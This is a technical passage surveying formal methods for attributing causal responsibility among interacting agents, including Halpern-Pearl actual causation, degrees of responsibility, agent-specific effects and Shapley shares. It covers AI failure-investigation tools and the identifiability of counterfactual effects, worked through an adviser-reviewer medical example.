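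### Actual causes

An actual cause is an event that was critical to a particular outcome in a particular case. The "but for" test is the simplest way to look for one, but it fails when a backup stands ready. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that repairs it, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the third and simplest version. An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

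1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had, changing the event averts the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. Dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing is therefore not a cause of a fire, because the cigarette is enough.

In symbols, the second condition is

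$$Y_{x',w}(u)\neq y,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $y$ is what actually happened, $u$ is the noise, $x'$ is an alternative value for the candidate cause, and $w$ stands for the actual values of the frozen variables.

In another version of the rock-throwing example, Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw still fails the "but for" test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. This distinction requires a model with a variable for whose rock hits. In a model with variables for only the two throws, Suzy and Billy have the same role, and only the two throws together are a cause.

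The two earlier versions also let us give the other variables values they never had, which made it too easy for something to count as a cause. Suppose an assassin decides against poisoning someone's coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under those versions, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, it is at most part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

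Freezing causes a problem when the frozen variable is another agent's response. In a variant that Halpern discusses, the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we freeze the poisoning and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under all three versions, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it. Halpern's remedy is to disregard worlds that are less normal than the real one, such as a world in which this assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote.

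We calculate a state-specific effect by freezing all later actions. But Halpern's definition lets us choose which variables to freeze, and one successful choice is enough to establish a cause.

### A degree of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a number. An action that isn't a cause has degree of responsibility 0. For a cause, the degree is

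$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the action.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So $k=5$, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, $k=0$ and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter has degree 1/501.

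Degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree doesn't act like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. It also doesn't measure the size of an effect, since it depends only on how close an action came to being decisive.

Chockler and Halpern used the oldest version of the definition, which lets us change other people's votes. The 2015 version doesn't, but we can count the members of a joint cause instead. Any six of the eleven voters could have reversed the result together, so each voter belongs to a joint cause with six members and again has a responsibility of 1/6.

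Chockler and Halpern deliberately omit a person's intentions and the alternatives they had from their definition of responsibility, though both seem to matter morally. They define blame separately because it depends on what the person knew.

### Agents who respond to one another

Unlike the voters, who decide independently, the reviewer decides after hearing the adviser. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic studied actual causes in this kind of situation in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), two years before the paper on agent-specific effects. In their model, agents don't see the full state. Each agent receives its own observations and summarizes what it has seen and done in an *information state*, which its policy uses to choose the next action.

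They found that both standard tests go wrong here, and they show it with two more poisoning stories.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the victim would still have died, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The "but for" cause is therefore the first poisoning together with the assassin's not poisoning the water the second time. It is odd to count that restraint as part of the cause, since the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned.

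In the other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold fixed that the wine is poisoned and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so by Halpern's definition the bodyguard's choice caused the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Adding considerations of normality doesn't fix the definition, because then nothing causes the death, not even the poisoning.

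Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that pays attention to why each agent acted:

1. Find a smallest set of actions that would have averted the outcome if they had all been different.
2. Run the model with those changes.
3. For each action in the set, check whether the agent would still have been in the same information state when choosing it. If so, the action is part of the actual cause. If not, it is only a *contingency*, a change we have to assume for the cause to make a difference.

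In the first story, the first poisoning is now the cause, and the change to the assassin's second action is a contingency. In the second story, the assassin's action is enough by itself, so the bodyguard's choice is no longer part of the cause.

To find the assassin-specific effect in the bodyguard story, suppose the antidote stays in the water but the assassin acts as though it were in the wine. The poison then goes into the water, and the victim lives. The assassin-specific effect of moving the antidote is therefore 1, the largest possible, although the total effect is 0. The bodyguard greatly influenced the assassin but had no influence over whether the victim survived.

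In this setting, the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is the highest value of $m/k$ over all causes, where $m$ counts the agent's own actions within the cause and $k$ now counts all the actions that have to change, including contingencies. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only once has degree 1, but one who was prepared to do it twice has degree 1/2, because averting the death takes two changes. An agent can therefore reduce its responsibility by planning to make the same harmful choice again. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of $k$, so that both assassins have degree 1. They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all the causes, because taking part in many of them is evidence of power over the outcome.

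They tested how often these problems arise in 250 games of a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. A team of two programs had failed to win each of these games. With six rounds, and so 12 actions for the team, Halpern's definition wrongly counted at least two actions as parts of causes in at least half of the games. When errors like these were corrected, the largest combined change in the two programs' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 0.5 and 1.12, depending on the method. Because these figures are maximums, they don't show how large the errors usually are.

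Even in a simple game, the outcome can have many causes. In one five-round game, every player always matched the prize and the result was a 0–0 draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency, each a minimal way in which the team could have won. Most of the responsibility shifted from one program to the other as the weighting took more of this information into account, so the choice of weights matters. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which concerns average performance rather than single outcomes, likewise concludes that no method of dividing blame is best, because desirable properties conflict. *Agent-Specific Effects* leaves no equivalent choice of weights once the analyst has fixed the agents and actions.

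Finding all the causes by exhaustive search, as the 2022 experiments did, is also slow. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced a tree search that almost always beat the simpler methods in its comparison. But the paper found that if the record contains too little information about the noise, a good estimate may be impossible even with unlimited computing time.

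### The power to prevent

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, measure how much each agent's strategy stood in the way of preventing the outcome. For a group of agents $J$, let

$$v(J)=\min_{\sigma_{-J}} P(\varphi),$$

the chance of the bad outcome $\varphi$ if the members of $J$ keep to their actual strategies and everyone outside does their best to prevent it. An agent's share is its Shapley value, calculated from how much $v$ rises when the agent joins the group.

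In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. They crash if neither stops. In fact neither car brakes.

| Cars that keep to not braking | What the others do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
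| Both | – | 1 |

Car 1 raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. Car 2 raises it from 0.12 to 0.2, or from 0.6 to 1. The shares are

$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64,\qquad \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24.$$

The two cars' shares add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because the probability of a crash was 0.12 even with both cars braking. If both brake and crash anyway, each car's share is 0.

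The two cars did the same thing, but car 1 gets more than twice as much responsibility because it had a better chance of stopping. This fits the idea that responsibility grows with the ability to prevent harm, but it also means that worse brakes reduce a car's share. If car 1 failed to stop 60% of the time, like car 2, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, while car 2's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. An operator who neglected car 1's brakes would look less responsible for the crash as a result. An analyst could add brake maintenance to the game as an earlier decision so that the neglect counts too, but would have to think of doing that.

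Two larger differences separate Mu and Najib's shares from agent-specific effects. The shares describe the agents' strategies rather than one factual run, so they involve no abduction and would be the same if the cars had been lucky. They are also calculated as if the agents outside the group act as well as they could, whereas agent-specific effects take the other agents' policies as given. The shares therefore depend on what everyone was able to do, including things they would never have done in practice.

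Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, but they suggest that designers could build agents that weigh their share against their rewards. They also show how to compute stable sets of strategies for such agents.

### Letting the others respond, or pinning them

When a system of several AI agents fails, an investigator can often rerun it with one step changed, but must decide what the other agents should do. Most recent tools let them respond to the change. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, such as acting at random, and uses a learned causal model to simulate how the other agents and the environment would react. The agent's score is the actual outcome minus the average simulated one, with an optional Shapley division. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose corrections to a single step and reruns everything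 after it. A step is responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success.

Letting the other agents respond gives a total effect, which has the problems described in the first section. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found another problem when the agents behave randomly. To test a step, Shah's program has the agent choose again at that point and then reruns the rest. Rerunning the later steps can make an irrelevant early step seem to matter, because a crucial later step may come out differently. Shah therefore picks the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. This method misses a bad choice that the agent would make every time, because choosing again then has no effect.

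How we treat the other steps can completely change how responsible a step looks. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If we hold one step at its bad value while testing the other, each looks fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2. Shah notes that each looks irrelevant if we let the other vary. The Shapley value splits the responsibility evenly. In an artificial test with a known total of 0.91, Shah's estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step got about zero.

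*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a design for recording and investigating what groups of AI agents do. It has not yet been built, but it would calculate both kinds of effect. The *systemic effect* of an agent or event is how much the chance of harm falls when we remove it and let everyone else respond. The *contingent effect* is the same difference with some other events pinned at their recorded values. Something is a cause if, for some set of pinned events, its contingent effect is clearly above a declared threshold. This is Halpern's 2015 definition, with reruns in place of structural equations.

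They want both because of what they call attribution laundering, in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no single agent is critical. Suppose agent B steps in whenever agent A is missing. Removing A then changes nothing as long as B can respond, but if we hold B fixed at its recorded inactivity, we see A's full effect.

Pinning doesn't help if A and B both acted and either act was enough, since B's recorded action causes the harm anyway. For such cases, Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

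$$\rho=\frac{v(\text{all})-\sum_a v(\{a\})}{v(\text{all})}.$$

Here $v$ is the systemic effect. If either agent's act alone was enough to cause the harm, removing one agent changes nothing and removing both averts the harm, so $\rho=1$. If the harm needed both agents, removing either would avert it, and $\rho=(1-2)/1=-1$. A value near 1 is a warning sign that the agents together caused a harm for which no single agent was needed. It doesn't prove intent, because engineers also add redundant agents for reliability.

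All these tools depend on faithful reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restored it several times. When a tool failed at random 5% of the time, the restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points but differed from the original run at nine. At a 20% failure rate, they differed from it at 20 points. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies all drew the same numbers, which differed from the original run's. Once the researchers restored that position too, the copies matched the original at all 24 points. The final grade was the same every time, so an investigator who compared only the results would have missed the problem. None of the rerun methods they surveyed reports how closely its reruns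 match the original.

For the adviser, letting the reviewer respond gives the total effect of 100, and holding the reviewer's actions fixed gives the state-specific effect of 0. Neither setting can give the reviewer-specific effect of 40, because that requires fixing the reviewer's actions to those from a run that never happened.

### What each account makes of the adviser

Actual causation is defined only for outcomes that either happened or didn't, so we have to decide which scores in the adviser–reviewer example count as bad. The table applies the accounts to three possible cut-offs. The Chockler–Halpern column uses the form $m/k$, and the 2022 column gives every cause equal weight.

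| Bad outcome | Smallest changes that avert it | Chockler–Halpern (adviser, reviewer) | 2022 method (adviser, reviewer) | Mu and Najib (adviser, reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | Recommend E; or accept C; or withhold the drug | 1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Score below 30 | Recommend E; or accept C and withhold the drug | 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Score below 50 | Recommend E | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

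The middle row shows why the correction for an agent's own contingencies matters. The reviewer needs two changes to prevent the outcome, because even after accepting C they would have given a weak patient the drug. Chockler–Halpern halves the reviewer's responsibility because of this second bad habit, while the 2022 method does not and gives the reviewer the same share as the adviser.

The cut-off has an even larger influence. As we raise the cut-off for an acceptable score, the reviewer's share under the 2022 method falls from 2/3 to zero, because a reviewer who receives a recommendation of C can't get the patient above 40. This isn't a serious problem if there is a natural cut-off, such as whether the patient died, but agent-specific effects have an advantage when the outcome is a matter of degree, because they don't need a cut-off.

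These accounts also show whether a person would have averted the outcome by acting differently, and with whose help. An inquiry can't learn from the reviewer-specific effect of 40 that the adviser, acting alone, could have prevented every version of the bad outcome, or that the reviewer couldn't have reached 50 whatever they did.

We can avoid the cut-off in Mu and Najib's method by replacing the chance of a bad outcome with the number of points lost from the best score of 100. This extension is not in their paper. In the original example, an adviser who sticks to C loses 60 points even with the best possible reviewer. A reviewer who sticks to their rules need not lose any, because the adviser can recommend E. Together they lose 100. The adviser's share is the average of 60 and 100, which is 80, and the reviewer's is the average of 0 and 40, which is 20.

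| Version of the example | Total effect of recommending E | Reviewer-specific effect | Adviser's share of points lost | Reviewer's share of points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Accepted C is as good as E | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewer accepts everything; C makes the patient critical | 100 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Reviewer overrides everything and always gives the drug | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

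In the first three rows, the reviewer's share rises and falls with the reviewer-specific effect, because the way the reviewer responds to E also happens to be the best way to treat a patient who gets C. In the bottom row, the reviewer ruins every case in the same way, so the adviser's choice changes neither the reviewer's behaviour nor the score, and both effects are 0. The reviewer still gets 70 of the 100 points because a better reviewer could have saved the patient. An agent-specific effect measures how much an agent's *change* of behaviour mattered, so it can't detect harm from behaviour that never changes.

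The 2022 definition also handles this reviewer badly if a score below 50 counts as the bad outcome. The smallest change that averts this outcome is for the adviser to recommend E and the reviewer to accept it. The reviewer would then have heard a different recommendation, so the override counts only as a contingency. The adviser gets a degree of 1/2 and the reviewer gets 0, although the reviewer would have overridden either recommendation. The rule that excused the powerless bodyguard therefore also excuses a reviewer who had a great deal of power over the outcome.

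## Whether these effects can be known from data

Every calculation so far used known rules. An investigator usually has only records, which show how often patients in a given condition improved after a given treatment and how often the clinician overrode the AI. A quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the causal graph and such observed probabilities alone. Agent-specific effects are usually not identifiable, and neither are most statements about what would have happened in a single case.

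### Two models that fit the same records

Avin and colleagues prove the basic point with two tiny models, given here with added medical labels. In each model, patients fall into three equally large groups that nobody can tell apart in advance.

| Group | Model 1, given C | Model 1, given E | Model 2, given C | Model 2, given E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dies | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
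| Second | Recovers | Dies | Recovers | Dies |
| Third | Recovers | Dies | Dies | Dies |

In both models, two thirds of patients recover with C and one third with E. If a patient received C and died, then in model 1 they must belong to the first group, so E would have saved them. In model 2 they must belong to the third group, so E would have failed too.

As in Pearl's example of a clinical trial, a larger trial wouldn't help, because no patient gets both treatments.

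### The recanting witness

Asking only for average effects, rather than effects in single cases, avoids this problem for the total causal effect but not for many path-specific effects. Avin and colleagues found a simple test that shows for which ones it fails.

The troublesome pattern has one arrow from the action to some variable $R$ and two separate arrows from $R$ to the outcome, where each arrow may stand for a longer chain. If the effect includes one of the two routes from $R$ to the outcome but not the other, $R$ is called a *recanting witness*. Like a witness who changes their story, $R$ behaves as if the action had one value along the first route and another along the second.

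In Avin and colleagues' AZT example, pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading patients to take antibiotics. If we switch off only the route through antibiotics, pneumonia becomes a recanting witness, and even ideal experiments can't determine the effect. If we instead switch off the route through painkillers, experiments can determine the effect, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They prove that when the noise terms are independent, an effect can in general be computed from experiments if and only if it has no recanting witness. In special cases such as linear models, an effect can be computed even with a recanting witness.

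For the adviser and the reviewer, the witness is the patient's condition. It affects the score directly, and it also affects the reviewer's decision about the drug. To see the consequences, take the version in which the reviewer accepts everything but still gives the drug unless the patient is stable, and add some chance to the patient's condition:

| | Critical | Weak | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
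| After C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After E | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The reviewer-specific effect of recommending E needs a patient in the condition that C produces and a drug decision $D$ for the condition that E would have produced. If $S_C$ and $S_E$ are those two conditions, the probability of a score $y$ in the mixed run is

$$\sum_{s,s',d} P(y_{s,d})\;P(d_{s'})\;P(S_C=s,\,S_E=s').$$

Experiments can supply the first two factors. The last factor is the probability that the same patient would be in condition $s$ after C and condition $s'$ after E. The two small models give different values for this probability.

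The percentages in the table fit at least two different average effects. A weak patient gains 30 points when the drug is withheld, and a critical one gains 20. A patient who is stable on C but would not have been stable on E loses 10 points, because the reviewer now gives them the drug. If the patients whom E would make stable include everyone who is stable on C, and the rest are critical on C, the average effect is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If they include everyone who is weak on C, and the rest are critical, it is 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 11 points.

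Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no agent-specific effect is identifiable if the outcome lies more than one time-step after the action. For an outcome two steps later, they show that the mixed run is the same as a path-specific calculation that switches off the arrows from the next state into the effect agents' decisions. That state also affects the outcome directly, so it is a recanting witness. Experimental data wouldn't change this result. The theorem doesn't cover outcomes one step after the action, but when all agents act at once, no later decision can influence those outcomes, so the effect is zero.

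A single round of suggestion and response is an exception, because the suggestion is the action itself and nothing between it and the outcome has to play two roles. If the noise is independent, ordinary records are enough to determine the effect. The problem arises in the second round, when the clinician responds to a patient whom the first suggestion has already affected.

### An assumption about luck

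To get an answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption they call noise monotonicity, which Pearl had introduced for variables with two values. It requires some ordering of a variable's values such that a larger noise term never yields a lower value, whatever the variable's direct causes are:

$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(pa,u_1) \preceq f(pa,u_2) \quad\text{for every } pa.$$

We can think of the noise as a patient's luck. Treatments may differ in how much luck a patient needs to end up stable, but if one patient is luckier than another under C, the first is never worse off than the second under E.

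In the example, let the order be critical, weak, stable, and let the noise be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The percentages then fix which noise values lead to which condition:

| Condition | Noise under C | Noise under E |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Weak | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Stable | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Suppose the adviser recommended C and the patient was weak. The noise was then between 0.5 and 0.8, and every value in that range leads to "stable" under E. The reviewer would therefore have withheld the drug, so the reviewer-specific effect is 40 − 10 = 30. If the patient was critical instead, the noise was between 0 and 0.5, so E would have left them critical with probability 40% and weak with probability 60%. The reviewer gives the drug in both cases, so the effect is 0.

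The same reasoning works for any variable $X$. Under each setting of its causes, a value of $X$ corresponds to an interval of noise, and the probability of several what-ifs holding together is the length of the overlap:

$$P\Big(\bigwedge_i x^i_{pa^i}\Big)=\max\Big(0,\;\min_i P(X\preceq x^i\mid pa^i)-\max_i P(X\prec x^i\mid pa^i)\Big).$$

For "weak after C and stable after E", this gives min(0.8, 1) − max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.3, so everyone who is weak after C would be stable after E. Every term on the right is an observed probability, so we can now compute the missing factor from the previous section. With independent noise, any counterfactual probability breaks down into pieces of this kind, so the assumption makes the counterfactual agent-specific effect identifiable. Earlier results of this type needed a stricter assumption, under which the outcome determines the exact noise value. Here, a whole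 interval of noise values can lead to the same condition.

### Why no record can refute it

Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that any multi-agent Markov decision process with fixed policies has a causal model that satisfies noise monotonicity. The recipe is the one behind the last table. List the values in order, add up their probabilities, and choose the first value at which the running total reaches the noise:

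$$f(pa,u)=\inf\{v : P(X\preceq v\mid pa)\ge u\}.$$

Because the assumption never conflicts with the data, the data can't support it. The recipe also works for every ordering, so observation can't tell us which ordering is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that the assumption restricts only the counterfactuals, not what anyone observes.

That restriction can be strong. When there are only two outcomes, noise monotonicity means that if C does better than E on average, E never saves a patient who would have died with C. The assumption is therefore consistent with model 2 but not model 1. A doctor could object that a drug that is worse for most people may still be better for someone allergic to the alternative.

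With three or more values, the ordering also matters. Suppose the order in the example is critical, stable, weak. Noise between 0.7 and 1 now leads to "weak" under both treatments, so the weak patient would still have been weak under E. The effect for that patient therefore drops from 30 to 0. For the critical patient, the effect rises from 0 to 12, because they would have been stable under E with probability 60%.

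Critical, weak, stable seems the natural order for a patient's condition, but any order for an agent's actions is much harder to defend. The AI in the sepsis simulator chooses among eight treatments, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and neither antibiotics nor ventilation is inherently "higher" than the other.

### The sampling algorithm

Once we have a model and a set of orderings, a short program estimates the effect. Its inputs are the model, the recorded run, the effect agents, the alternative action, the outcome and the number of samples $H$. Suppose the run is the one with the weak patient and the outcome is "a score of at least 40". The program works as follows.

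1. Set two counters to zero, $h$ for samples and $c$ for successes.
2. While $h$ is less than $H$, repeat steps 3 to 7.
3. Draw noise values that fit the recorded run. This is abduction. For the weak patient, it means drawing a number between 0.5 and 0.8, say 0.6.
4. Add 1 to $h$.
5. Replay the run with the alternative action and the same noise. With E and a noise of 0.6, the patient is stable and the reviewer withholds the drug.
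6. Make a list of later actions. For the effect agents, copy the actions from the replay in step 5. For everyone else, copy them from the record.
7. Replay the run again with the original action, the same noise and the listed actions. The patient is weak and doesn't get the drug, so the score is 40. If the outcome of interest occurs, add 1 to $c$.
8. After the last sample, return $c/H$, minus 1 if the outcome occurred in the recorded run.

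Here every sample is a success and the recorded score was only 10, so the program returns 1.

The assumptions make step 3 easy. The record includes every state and action, and the noise terms are independent, so we can draw each term separately, from the interval of noise values that lead to the recorded state or action.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the model reproduces the observed probabilities and noise monotonicity holds with the orderings used. With 100 samples, as in their experiments, the standard error is at most 0.05. More samples would reduce that error but would not remove any bias caused by a wrong ordering.

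### Testing the estimates on a graph

The researchers needed a case where they knew the true causal model to find out how much errors in the inputs matter. They used a simple game in which six agents cross a graph from one starting point to a final column of three nodes. At each of four steps, an agent moves up, straight or down. The team succeeds if exactly two agents reach each final node.

All six agents follow the same basic rule. They go straight unless the node is crowded, in which case they sometimes move towards a row with fewer than two agents. They differ in how often they ignore the rule and move at random, from 5% of the time for the first agent to 30% for the sixth. The researchers built the model to satisfy noise monotonicity, with the moves in the order up, down, straight.

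Researchers collected 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.75 on success. For each action, they computed the agent-specific effect through each of the 31 non-empty sets of effect agents that the other five agents can form.

In one test, the program used slightly wrong probabilities for how often each agent moves at random. Errors of up to 0.05 did little harm, especially when the true effect was small. This test is fairly demanding for the first agent, whose probability is only 0.05, but easy for the sixth.

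The other test gave the program a wrong ordering of the three moves. Some wrong orderings made the estimates much worse, but the exact reverse of the right one did little harm. Reversing an ordering turns a noise value $u$ into $1-u$, which leaves every overlap in the formula above the same length, so in theory the answer doesn't change. The small remaining error probably comes from the limited number of samples. With three moves, only the choice of the middle one matters, so the six possible orderings amount to three different assumptions.

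This test shows what happens when an analyst picks the wrong ordering although a right one exists, so it doesn't cover worlds like model 1, where no ordering is right. The sepsis results changed little under other orderings, but they were mainly averages over thousands of actions. In a single case, such as the weak patient's, a different ordering can erase the whole effect.

### Worlds that no experiment can combine

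Many statisticians who study mediation object more fundamentally that a natural indirect effect combines a patient who received C with the decision the reviewer would have made under E, and no experiment can produce both for the same patient. Computing such an effect from data requires assuming *cross-world independence*, meaning that how the patient would respond to C and a particular decision by the reviewer is statistically independent of what the reviewer would have decided under E. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports that the dispute has roughly divided the field into "skeptics" and "advocates". The skeptics mainly object that no experiment can enforce this assumption, so none can refute it either.

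Structural causal models with independent noise include the assumption of cross-world independence. The single round of suggestion and response above was identifiable only because of this assumption. Sceptics prefer weaker models, which assume independence only among things that could happen together in one world. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that natural direct and indirect effects are never identifiable in those models. An agent-specific effect combines up to three worlds, so it is unlikely to be identifiable in them either.

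Advocates can reply that the sceptics' objection counts as much against the total counterfactual effect, and most talk of blame, as against agent-specific effects. Someone who rejects every cross-world quantity can't ask "Would this patient have lived with E?", because that question also compares two worlds for one patient.

The objection that these effects can't be known from data has less force when the whole system is a computer program. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) notes that path-specific effects over more than one time-step aren't identifiable from experiments, but that in a simulation one can assume the independence needed to identify them. A programmer can rerun a simulation with the same random numbers and inspect all the counterfactual worlds. But the answer is then a fact about the program, and may depend on details that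 nobody thought about. For example, the code might pick the patient's condition by comparing a random number with a list of probabilities. If the conditions happened to be listed in the order critical, stable, weak, the effect for the weak patient would be 0 instead of 30.

Treatments that last many rounds pose a further difficulty. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption* credits the statistician Vanessa Didelez with observing that natural effects aren't well defined when the outcome is survival and the intermediate variable unfolds over time. Agent-specific effects seem to have the same problem. If the patient would have died in round 8 of the alternative run but is still alive in round 9 of the mixed run, the alternative run has no round 9 decision by the clinician to copy. A model can supply a default action, but then the result depends on the default.

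### Can an agent's act be split?

The sceptics' main alternative is to split the treatment into parts. Robins and Richardson proposed this in 2010, and people now call the results *separable effects*. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes one component of the treatment that influences only the intermediate variable and another that influences the outcome only directly. Someone could then give a patient one component without the other and observe what happens in a single world. Pearl's drug that causes headaches is a good candidate, since a manufacturer might produce a version that doesn't cause them.

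A recommendation seems even easier to split into the part the reviewer hears and the part that determines what the patient gets if the reviewer accepts. In the first round, a hospital could in principle tell the reviewer "E" and deliver C. That would be unethical with real patients, but researchers could do it in a simulation or a training exercise. They could then measure the effect through the reviewer with an ordinary experiment. Estimating it from existing records would still require that no hidden factor influences both the reviewer's decision and the outcome.

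The second round is harder because the reviewer is by then responding to the patient's condition, which depends on the treatment and also affects the score. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption* finds that separable effects no longer isolate the route through the intermediate variable in this situation. Splitting the recommendation isn't enough, because the patient's condition is now the recanting witness. We would have to split the condition too, by showing the reviewer a false chart that doesn't match the patient's real condition.

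To measure the agent-specific effect, the reviewer would have to see the chart this patient would have had under E, which nobody has. An experimenter could instead use the chart of a randomly chosen patient who did receive E. In the example, half of those patients are stable, so the reviewer would withhold the drug half the time, and the weak patient would gain 15 points on average. Over all patients, the average gain would be 8.5 points, which is within the range of 6 to 11. An experiment could confirm this number, but it measures the reviewer's reaction to E patients in general, and an inquiry into one patient's death needs the reaction to that patient.

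Researchers are still looking for other ways to learn these effects from data. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026), for instance, proposes different assumptions under which a cross-world effect becomes a mixture of comparisons, each made within a single world.

### Settling for a range

A more cautious response is to report the full range of values that fit the data. Statisticians have derived bounds of this kind for natural direct and indirect effects, and the range of 6 to 11 above is a simple example. For single cases, the bounds can be very wide. Without an assumption about luck, the chance that E would have left the weak patient stable could be anything from 0 to 1, so the reviewer-specific effect could be anything from 0 to 30.

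Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate bounds of this kind for decision processes with a single agent. They start from a general method that treats each noise value as a list of what would happen next for every state and every action. Each way of assigning probabilities to these lists is a different causal model. The method searches for the assignments that fit the known transition probabilities and give the smallest and largest counterfactual probability. With 10 states and two actions there are $10^{20}$ lists, so the search is impractical for most problems. Lally and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, short formulas always give the same bounds as the search.

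Because bounds without assumptions are often too wide to use, they add two assumptions, which an analyst can drop:

- *Counterfactual stability:* A different action would have changed the outcome to some other one only if it raises the probability of that other outcome by a larger factor than it raises the probability of the outcome that occurred.
- *Counterfactual monotonicity:* The outcome that occurred doesn't become less likely under another action because we observed it. An outcome that could have occurred but didn't doesn't become more likely.

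Their first example shows how a range can be enough to act on. An agent can take one of two actions. The first gives a reward of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the second gives the same rewards with probabilities 0.08, 0.82 and 0.1. The first action is better on average. But suppose the agent took it and got 0. With the same luck, it would get 0 again, whereas the second action would have earned 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.82. The second action would therefore have been better, by an unknown amount, in every model that satisfies the assumptions.

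Applied to the adviser and the reviewer, the formulas give a surprising result. The table lists the reviewer-specific effect of recommending E, depending on the patient's condition in the factual run:

| Assumption | Weak patient | Critical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Noise monotonicity, "weak" in the middle | 30 | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity, any other ordering | 0 | 12 |
| Counterfactual stability and monotonicity | 0 to 15 | 6 to 10 |
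| None | 0 to 30 | 0 to 20 |

The natural ordering and the assumptions of Lally and colleagues contradict each other for both patients. Under the natural ordering, a weak patient was fairly lucky, so E would certainly have made them stable. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the patient's chance of becoming stable with E can't exceed the usual 50%, because they could have become stable with C and didn't. Both ideas sound sensible and no data could refute them, so an analyst who adopts either should at least report the range in the bottom row as well.

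The extra assumptions also don't always narrow the range by much. In a version of the sepsis simulator, Lally and colleagues found that the bounds on a single transition had an average width of 0.140 without the assumptions and 0.138 with them. In a highly random grid game, the average widths were 0.646 and 0.552. The uncertainty can grow quickly over a long series of transitions.

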